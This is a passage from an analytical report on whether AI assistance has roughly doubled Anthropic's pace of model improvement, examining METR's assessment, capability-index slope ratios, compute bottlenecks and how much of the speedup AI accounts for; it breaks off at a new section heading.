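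Some improvements seem to need scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, a lab that sped up its research but not its growth in compute could develop better algorithms but lack the compute to exploit them.

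However, the history of AI progress fits poorly with the idea that research strictly requires large experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, points out that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, though not against one of 0.5 or 0.7.

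### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson was responding to sceptics who doubt that automated researchers could accelerate progress for long without more hardware. Economists typically estimate the elasticity between labour and capital, such as machinery, at about 0.45 to 0.87 in other parts of the economy, and one study found 0.7 for American manufacturing. If 0.7 held for AI research, and labour and compute mattered equally, a lab with the same compute could never exceed about six times its current pace of progress, however many brilliant researchers it added.

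Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible because, with unlimited cognitive effort, a lab could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of its software. A factory making washing machines has no equivalent options. He also argues that labs can run more experiments on the same chips as algorithms become more efficient. He favours a range of 0.83 to 1 for the elasticity.

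He also notes that the economic studies measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The sample is small, and the result has little bearing on help with programming. It would be more relevant to agents that could choose experiments as well as the best researchers do.

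Critics of the low-ceiling argument also cite past growth in compute and labour. One forum participant estimates that compute for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two could not easily replace each other, one of them would probably be the only real bottleneck by now. Since compute grew faster, that bottleneck could well be labour, in which case speeding up staff would help more than the table suggests. The sceptics can reply that useful experiments have also become larger.

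Much of this dispute concerns a future in which labs have thousands of times more research labour. For the uplifts that people have reported so far, the choice of value within Davidson's range makes a modest difference. An uplift of 4 gives a speedup of 1.66 to 1.74.

### Can agents make compute go further?

The calculations so far assume that AI doesn't change the value of each experiment, but agents can raise it. They can find a bug before a run begins, try an idea on a smaller model first, or notice that a run has failed and free its chips. Greenblatt observes that testing code takes less effort with AI, which makes some kinds of error rarer. Agents can also improve the software that runs on the chips. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%.

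Under Greenblatt's rule, if staff work four times as fast and each chip yields 1.4 times as much useful experimental evidence as before, algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast (4^0.55 × 1.4^0.45) and overall progress doubles. If staff worked only 1.55 times as fast, each chip would have to yield about 4.5 times as much evidence for overall progress to double, which is far harder to believe.

Strictly, a labour uplift should already include these gains, which would raise it from 4 to about 5.3 in the first example. But people surveyed about their own output are unlikely to count the experiments that never crashed, and Kwa's formula omits these gains because it starts from the amount of code. The objection is therefore a reason to think some estimates of labour uplift are too low, but not to reject the conversion.

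These savings have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip software that already runs at 50% of the maximum efficiency, so its speed can at most double. Agents also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much more a lab learns from each experiment when agents help. METR saw no sign that compute or anything else would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

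### How long would a speedup last?

Greenblatt's rule describes the immediate effect of a higher labour uplift. Because ideas get harder to find, a single jump in research effort raises the pace only temporarily, and AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain a doubled pace. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model so that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. If AI doubled research effort once and effort then went on tripling, algorithmic progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate. The lab would end up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

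Research could keep accelerating because better algorithms make better models, which then do more research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Raising a model's score by one point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which they model as requiring about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

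For a rough comparison, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If AI went from not raising staff productivity at all to quadrupling it over those 16 points, productivity grew about 9% per point. This estimate of AI's effect is high, because it treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. Under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research effort would have grown only about 2.15-fold, or 5% per point.

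A lab can double its pace before it reaches the 15% threshold if its staff, chips and models all keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues also expect recent models to add more per point than earlier ones, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

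## Are Anthropic's models improving twice as fast as before?

Converting staff productivity into progress requires an exponent that nobody has measured well. A more direct approach is to check whether scores now rise faster from one of a lab's models to the next than they used to. Anthropic began publishing such estimates in April 2026, and METR's November figure of 1.9 is another. These estimates include every cause of faster progress, not only AI.

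### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it stays informative for a few years at most. Early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. In both cases, a much better model may score only slightly higher. The ECI avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. In the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

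Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a number α that describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable gets 73%, and one 20 points more capable gets 88%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

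The models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested on one benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on a harder one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two results would connect GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch sets the scale by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

A steady pace of research should appear on this scale as a roughly straight line, and doubling the pace should double the line's slope. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 15% more algorithmic efficiency per point, 15 points a year would mean that efficiency grows roughly eightfold each year, and 30 points a year would mean that it grows about 66-fold, or roughly eight squared.

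Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's index, but his best guess was that it contains more coding and agentic (multi-step) tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. If he is right, the AECI is the better guide to whether models are becoming more useful for AI research. But outsiders can't recalculate it, and a company may work harder on the skills that its own benchmarks measure.

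### The choice of break date

To calculate a slope ratio, Anthropic plots its models' scores over time, including only models that were its best so far. It then chooses a break date, estimates the slope before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of break date can affect the ratio.

| Break at the release of | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
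|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | About 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, but the later slope more than doubles because so few models determine it. It is fitted to three models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview) when the break is at Opus 4.5, and to only the last two when the break is at Opus 4.6. A line through two points fits perfectly even if one of them is unusual.

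The dates are uncertain too. On a rough reading of Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. That is 48 points a year, or three times the old slope. (Anthropic's fitted slope is steeper still, so its exact scores or dates must have been somewhat different.) But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the general public. Todd suggests allowing another month for a full release, which would make the gain 8 points in three months, or about twice the old slope.

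Todd heard that Anthropic had set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores slightly too high. This distorts comparisons with other companies' models, but it matters less here because stretching a scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### A single jump or a steeper line?

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line through the company's earlier models, which is within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 doesn't count toward the slope ratio because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so set no new record, but Anthropic's ordinary product line was still improving at its old pace. That doesn't show that Mythos Preview failed to speed up research, since it had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

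The system card for Opus 4.7 gives the earlier rate of improvement as 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic's models would have reached Mythos Preview's score about five months later than they did.

A model can be ahead of trend even if the pace of research hasn't changed. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and a lab cannot make such a leap every two months. He also noted that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have just caught up. When outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on the trend for the whole industry. Mythos Preview was therefore far ahead of Anthropic's own trend, but not clearly ahead of what one would expect from the best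 lab.

A single jump looks like a lasting acceleration at first, but not later. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 5.8 points at once and then kept improving at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. The table shows their average pace since just before the jump, divided by the old pace.

| Time since just before the jump | Points gained | Points expected at the old pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
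| 6 months | 12.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 19.4 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 33.0 | 27.2 | 1.2 |

In April 2026, the large ratios were therefore weak evidence of a faster pace. If they had come from Mythos Preview alone, they should have shrunk towards 1.4 by the autumn.

### Later system cards and unreleased models

The ratios fell from 4.3 but then stopped falling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it also covers newer models that Anthropic had not released.

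The newer models are the three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal scores of unreleased models rule that out. A rough calculation supports him. At 1.9 times its old pace of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have ended the year about 12 points above its former trend, twice as far above it as Mythos Preview was. One jump the size of Mythos Preview's would not explain that gap, although two would. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which eliminates one of Todd's two favoured explanations.

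Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues more generally that outsiders who test only what a company sells will notice an acceleration late. The delay between training and release can also distort estimates of the acceleration. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training, and Anthropic typically releases a model three months after training ends. Fifteen months of progress would then appear to have taken twelve, and a true ratio of 1.5 would look like 1.9. METR had the dates when training ended, so it could avoid this mistake.

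### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published it on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything would soon stop it from accelerating further.

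Anthropic gave them AECI scores for its internal models, with samples of the tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them. They also received:

- historical figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount
- counts of code and pull requests, including some for individual research teams
- internal analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model
- documents about research that agents had done on their own.

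The 15 or so staff interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. METR met often with two researchers who it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI use is metered, and METR used most of them for data analysis. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions, which is probably a stronger pressure than the free tokens. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that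 METR is funded by donations but has received access and tokens from several AI companies.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that split. The cancellation left a gap in the assessment but has no bearing on how fast the models' scores rose.

The redactions are a more serious limitation. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could state its main conclusions freely, but the public version lacks most of its best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this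 evidence was open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it, so the full report would not necessarily settle the matter.

### What METR found

METR's central conclusion was that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion is a judgment that takes account of the index, the interviews and the redacted evidence. The results from the index alone were:

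| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range of estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts for random scatter in the scores, assuming that METR set up the main analysis correctly. It includes a doubling of the pace and excludes no change. The second row shows how much the estimate varies when the analysis is set up differently. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about 13 months of progress at the old rate in its latest year, which would leave little acceleration to explain, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress.

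Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks seemed to match the progress from October 2023 to October 2025. Some members of the team disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate that progress was about twice as fast.

According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle, given diminishing returns and the need for compute. Its conclusion is a little more persuasive for going against what it expected, but readers have to take the evidence on trust.

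METR's central estimate is about 2, with a wide range around it, so its conclusion makes a speedup of at least twofold about as likely as not. The evidence is much stronger that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

A slope ratio can be high because the later pace was fast or because the earlier pace was slow. METR says one of the main reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration is that growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than its pace in those years, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

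The estimate for all developers is only 1.4, which makes this worry more concrete. METR offers two explanations for why it is so low, and both could be partly true. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration was a correction and the estimate for Anthropic should be lowered. This would fit Todd's suggestion in the spring that the company was catching up. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poorer guide to real progress, and the 1.4 would deserve less weight.

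A lab can catch up without speeding up its own research, by learning from its rivals' published methods and products, but this source of progress runs out once the lab is in front. If the industry's best models improve by 15 points a year and a lab that starts 7 points behind draws level in a year, the lab has gained 22 points and improved about 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. It can't gain on them this way again the following year, because it is no longer behind.

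METR's main comparison starts in March 2024, so it measures Anthropic's latest year against a period when AI was already advancing quickly. Todd reports that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster industry-wide trend to early 2024. A baseline that reached far back into the slower years before then would have made almost any recent period look like an acceleration.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes the ECI as a common measure of progress for the leading companies, warns that a moving baseline can hide a gradual acceleration. If the pace rises by 20% every year, comparing each year with the previous one always gives a ratio of 1.2, even though the pace has doubled after four years.

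### Why October 2025?

Random scatter makes some stretches of any record look steeper than others, so an analyst who puts the break just before a steep stretch will tend to overestimate the acceleration, even unintentionally. The jump from 1.86 to 4.3 in the Mythos Preview card is an extreme case. METR's October 2025 break is less vulnerable to this bias because a full year of models follows it, but it still comes just before the period that had already attracted attention.

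Statistical methods can make the choice less arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven shapes for a trend. One method uses a single straight line unless a break improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, and estimates the break's position from the data. Another fits separate lines to models that reason at length and models that don't, which allows for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. The others include several curves that steepen without a break.

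Such methods work best with a lot of data. Anthropic's line through Opus 4.6 was fitted to only eight models, and a handful of later ones determine the slope since October 2025. With so few points, a straight line with one break, a line with two jumps and a smooth upward curve could all fit well.

The current pace depends on how the speedup happened. If the pace rose suddenly in October 2025 and then stayed the same, it was 1.9 times the old rate both over the past year and in the latest month. If it rose steadily from its old level over the year, an average of 1.9 means that it had reached about 2.8 times the old rate by the end. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. If the gains instead came in two jumps, the pace between them may never have changed.

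### Benchmarks that are too easy, or too tidy

Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its best models get nearly everything right. An index can still work with some saturated benchmarks if it also includes hard ones, but its estimates become less exact. With α at 0.1 in Epoch's formula, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, whereas a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points, or about half a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A few mislabelled answers or lucky guesses could produce a difference of that size on one benchmark, although averaging over many benchmarks would reduce the effect.

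METR ran into the same problem with its main measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

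This made time horizons a weak check on the AECI in the spring. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, and on or slightly below it for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. He predicted from Mythos Preview's AECI score that the model would have a time horizon of about 40 hours at the 50% level, but the longest task in the set would take a person only 30 hours. Even a clear result would not have been fully independent evidence, since both measures probably depend heavily on agentic coding.

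Saturation adds noise to the estimate, but the kind of task in the index could bias it. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. That excludes work like deciding which experiment deserves a share of the lab's chips. Labs can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so scores on these problems may rise faster than general ability. If so, 1.9 overstates the improvement in what Anthropic's models can do outside the index. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extended to broader and vaguer work.

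The AECI may also understate how fast the models are improving. METR found that it had sometimes grown less than the models' effects on the real world. For example, a slightly more reliable agent can score only a little higher but be much more useful, because an engineer can leave it alone overnight instead of supervising it constantly.

### Responses to the assessment

Anthropic did not dispute the result. In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

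This explanation is plausible, but the company still controls which evidence the public sees. Mowshowitz thinks METR's report makes only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the unredacted report. A sceptic can reply that hidden evidence should not count for much, particularly when the people who saw it disagreed about what it meant. Without that evidence, only the index remains, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9.

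Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's published accounts understated the acceleration. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report, and KSL quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

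McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the weeks after METR's report.

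## How much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This may be because AI is helping the staff, but a lab can also speed up by hiring more people, finding a better training method or recovering from a slow period. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

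### What else could have caused it?

METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, but steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in scores, so compute could cause an acceleration only by growing faster. For example, if training compute quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, it would add the same number of points a year in both periods.

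Outsiders had suspected since the spring that compute was behind Mythos Preview's jump in scores, because the model seemed to be much larger than the Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cited leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier called Capybara, but found no reliable compute estimates.

The philosopher Toby Ord has since made a similar argument about METR's result, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). Ord argues that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that after allowing for such a jump at Mythos Preview, scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough check gives a similar answer. Anthropic gained about 26 points in a year at 1.9 times its old pace of 13.6 points a year. Without the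 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat the old trend, it would have gained about 20, or 1.5 times the old pace.

If Ord is right, METR's 80% is too high, because the bigger run would account for about half of the acceleration and AI for at most the other half. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This is a fair defense of METR, but outsiders still cannot settle the question, because they cannot see the compute figures and have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of them.

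Like compute, staff would steepen the line only by growing faster than before. METR had Anthropic's headcount and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. She also doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

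New training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation for the speedup. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Better training data could also make progress easier. In either case, the same researchers would produce larger improvements without working any faster.

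The last alternative is that Anthropic was catching up after an unusually slow start. METR took this possibility seriously because the acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it and ended up convinced.

These explanations overlap with help from AI. If agents test 50 variations of a reinforcement learning method and one works, the gain comes from a new method, but Anthropic might not have found it for another six months without the agents. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how much later each improvement would have come without AI, and we could not learn that even with full access to the company's records.

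### Why the causes probably changed during the year

METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. The staff surveys fit this view. In August 2025, Anthropic's employees put their productivity at 1.5 times what it would be without AI. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that means AI made progress less than 1.2 times as fast. If Anthropic's models really began improving 1.9 times as fast in October, something other than AI must have caused most of the acceleration at first.

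Suppose the pace then stayed at 1.9 times its old level all year. The table shows how the causes would have had to change, using 1.17 for AI's effect at the start of the year and METR's 80% at the end.

| | Speedup from AI | Speedup from everything else | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.17 | 1.63 | 1.9 |
| October 2026 | 1.67 | 1.14 | 1.9 |

The other causes would have had to fade just as AI's help grew. This is possible, because a new training method or source of data brings its largest gains early. Rodriguez describes METR's reasoning in a similar way, saying that hiring, data or a breakthrough may have started the speedup but cannot explain why it has lasted. Still, it would be a coincidence if the two changes cancelled out exactly. It is at least as likely that progress sped up by a factor of less than 1.9 at first and more later, which would make AI's current effect larger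 than the table suggests.

The changing mix also weakens the timing evidence that AI caused the speedup. Rodriguez points out that the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but by METR's own account, AI may not have been the main cause in those months.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR's headline conclusion, which is more cautious than the 80% figure, is that AI is probably responsible for "a majority" of today's acceleration, with significant uncertainty. The 80% figure is the team's best guess within that range, after weighing many kinds of evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation or see how much weight each kind of evidence received.

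The redactions matter more for estimating AI's share of the speedup than for measuring the pace of progress. Outsiders can debate the pace using published scores, but to estimate AI's share they would need to know what is driving the speedup, and Anthropic withheld that information.

Some of the evidence is public. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One said that Anthropic was finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also had data on individual teams and on the company's spending on agents over time. Unlike benchmark scores, records like these could show whether the teams that used AI most had also sped up most.

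METR lists giving too little weight to causes other than AI among the main reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. An investigator who rules out compute and finds nothing else large enough may credit AI with whatever is left, including the effects of causes that nobody thought to measure. The interviews and surveys partly guard against this because they are direct evidence that AI helped, but they are poor evidence of how much.

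### What is 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration?

There are two reasonable ways to do this calculation. The simpler one credits AI with a share of the extra progress. Anthropic's old pace was 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is 25.8, so the extra progress is 12.2 points a year. If AI accounts for 80% of it, or 9.8 points, AI raised the pace from 13.6 to 23.4 points a year, or 1.72 times the old pace.

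This method adds up the contributions of each cause. But if AI makes researchers 50% faster and a new method makes each hour of research 20% more productive, the combined effect is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8, rather than the 1.7 that adding would give. When causes multiply like this, it makes more sense to divide up the logarithm of the acceleration. The 1.9 then splits into two factors, about 1.67 from AI (1.9^0.8) and about 1.14 from everything else (1.9^0.2).

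By both methods, the effect of AI is less than a doubling. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25 by the first method (1 + 1 ÷ 0.8) or about 2.4 by the second (2^1.25). Both figures are within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the benchmark trend, and within the wider range of 1.3 to 3 that METR said would not surprise it. The next table uses the second method and also varies AI's share.

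| Total acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.9 |
| 2.4 | 1.55 | 2.01 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3 |

METR did not attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. If we assume that the range is centred on 2 and has an 80% chance of containing the true total, the chance that the total reaches the required 2.25 is roughly one in three. Uncertainty about AI's share could move that estimate in either direction.

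The calculation also leaves out AI's contribution before October 2025. METR compared Anthropic's latest year with a period when its staff already used chatbots and, towards the end, coding agents. *AI 2027* put AI's effect on algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.13 in April 2025, or about 1.09 for overall progress under Greenblatt's rule. AI's total effect, compared with having no AI, would then be 1.67 × 1.09, or about 1.8. A total acceleration of just over 2.1 would be enough for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. This adjustment is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, but it brings the central figure closer to 2.

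### How much of AI's effect comes from coding agents?

All these figures cover everything AI does at Anthropic, including running experiments and interpreting results, so the effect of coding assistance alone must be smaller.

Kwa estimates a labour uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone, which corresponds to a progress speedup of about 1.4 under Greenblatt's rule. A speedup of 1.67 from all uses of AI would require a labour uplift of about 3.5. On these numbers, coding agents produced around 70% of AI's effect on progress and a little over half of the whole acceleration. The comparison is loose because Kwa's estimate covers one quarter and METR's index covers a year.

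It also relies on a conversion rule that may need revising. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt has said he was seriously wrong about how much speedup to expect in 2026. He may have underestimated how much AI helps researchers, or how much of that help turns into better models. If he underestimated how much turns into better models, a smaller labour uplift would be enough to explain METR's result, and coding agents could account for more of it.

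Cotra's calculation gives a much higher labour uplift. She starts from a doubling of overall progress and reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Because ideas get harder to find, she guesses that sustaining the higher pace after several months takes an uplift of about 10.

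Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because she says a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible, so answers of 5 or 20 might have seemed to fit too. The staff were also estimating their own productivity in an informal poll. Still, the calculation makes the high answers harder to dismiss. If AI is responsible for most of a doubling, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done.

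### Assistance or autonomous research?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through research it does entirely on its own. In his statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and Rodriguez reports that researchers had noticed early examples of them in several parts of the training process.

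This is compatible with Anthropic's own figures. Early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, with people supervising. Supervised work is not fully autonomous, and a quarter of the work may be much less than a quarter of the value if people hand over the routine projects first.

In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast is fragile because the trend covers less than a year, and the remaining work includes choosing research goals, where Claude has been weakest.

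A researcher who uses agents as assistants and checks every result can direct only a limited number of them, and Anthropic's staff were already short of time to read what their agents wrote. That limit would no longer apply if agents could complete projects without her. A speedup of around 1.7 that comes mostly from assistance is therefore weak evidence about the speedup from more autonomous agents.

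### Did METR find a bottleneck?

Gains in labour may not lead to progress if something else is in short supply. METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it was not confident in this finding and warned that it might have missed something important.

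The finding makes it more plausible that gains in labour are turning into progress. If chips for experiments were already the main limit, Anthropic's records would probably show it. However, METR asked whether anything would stop progress, and a shortage of compute can reduce the benefit of faster staff without stopping it.

Davidson draws a stronger conclusion from the past year, arguing that it rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. AI has made labour grow much faster and the growth of compute has not sped up, yet progress has roughly doubled its pace. A calculation supports him if METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute and a labour exponent of 0.4, the highest possible speedup is about 1.67. An AI effect of 1.67 would mean that Anthropic had already reached that ceiling, which is absurd.

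But if AI caused only half of the acceleration, its effect was 1.38, and a labour uplift of 3.2 would produce that even with the same strict bottleneck. A sceptic who is sure that compute is a severe constraint can therefore conclude instead that 80% is too high. Davidson observes, however, that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI caused it has to believe that research effort has produced more progress than expected, which would also make a future acceleration more likely.

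He still thinks it's plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, for example if many of the best algorithms show their value only in ever larger training runs.

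## Has Anthropic reached its own twofold warning threshold?

In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had not met the threshold in its safety policy for a doubled pace of AI progress. In November it told prospective investors that it had. Anthropic based the new decision on what it expects from future models, not on a doubling measured in between. The threshold also differs from a progress speedup of 2.

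### What the policy counts as a doubling

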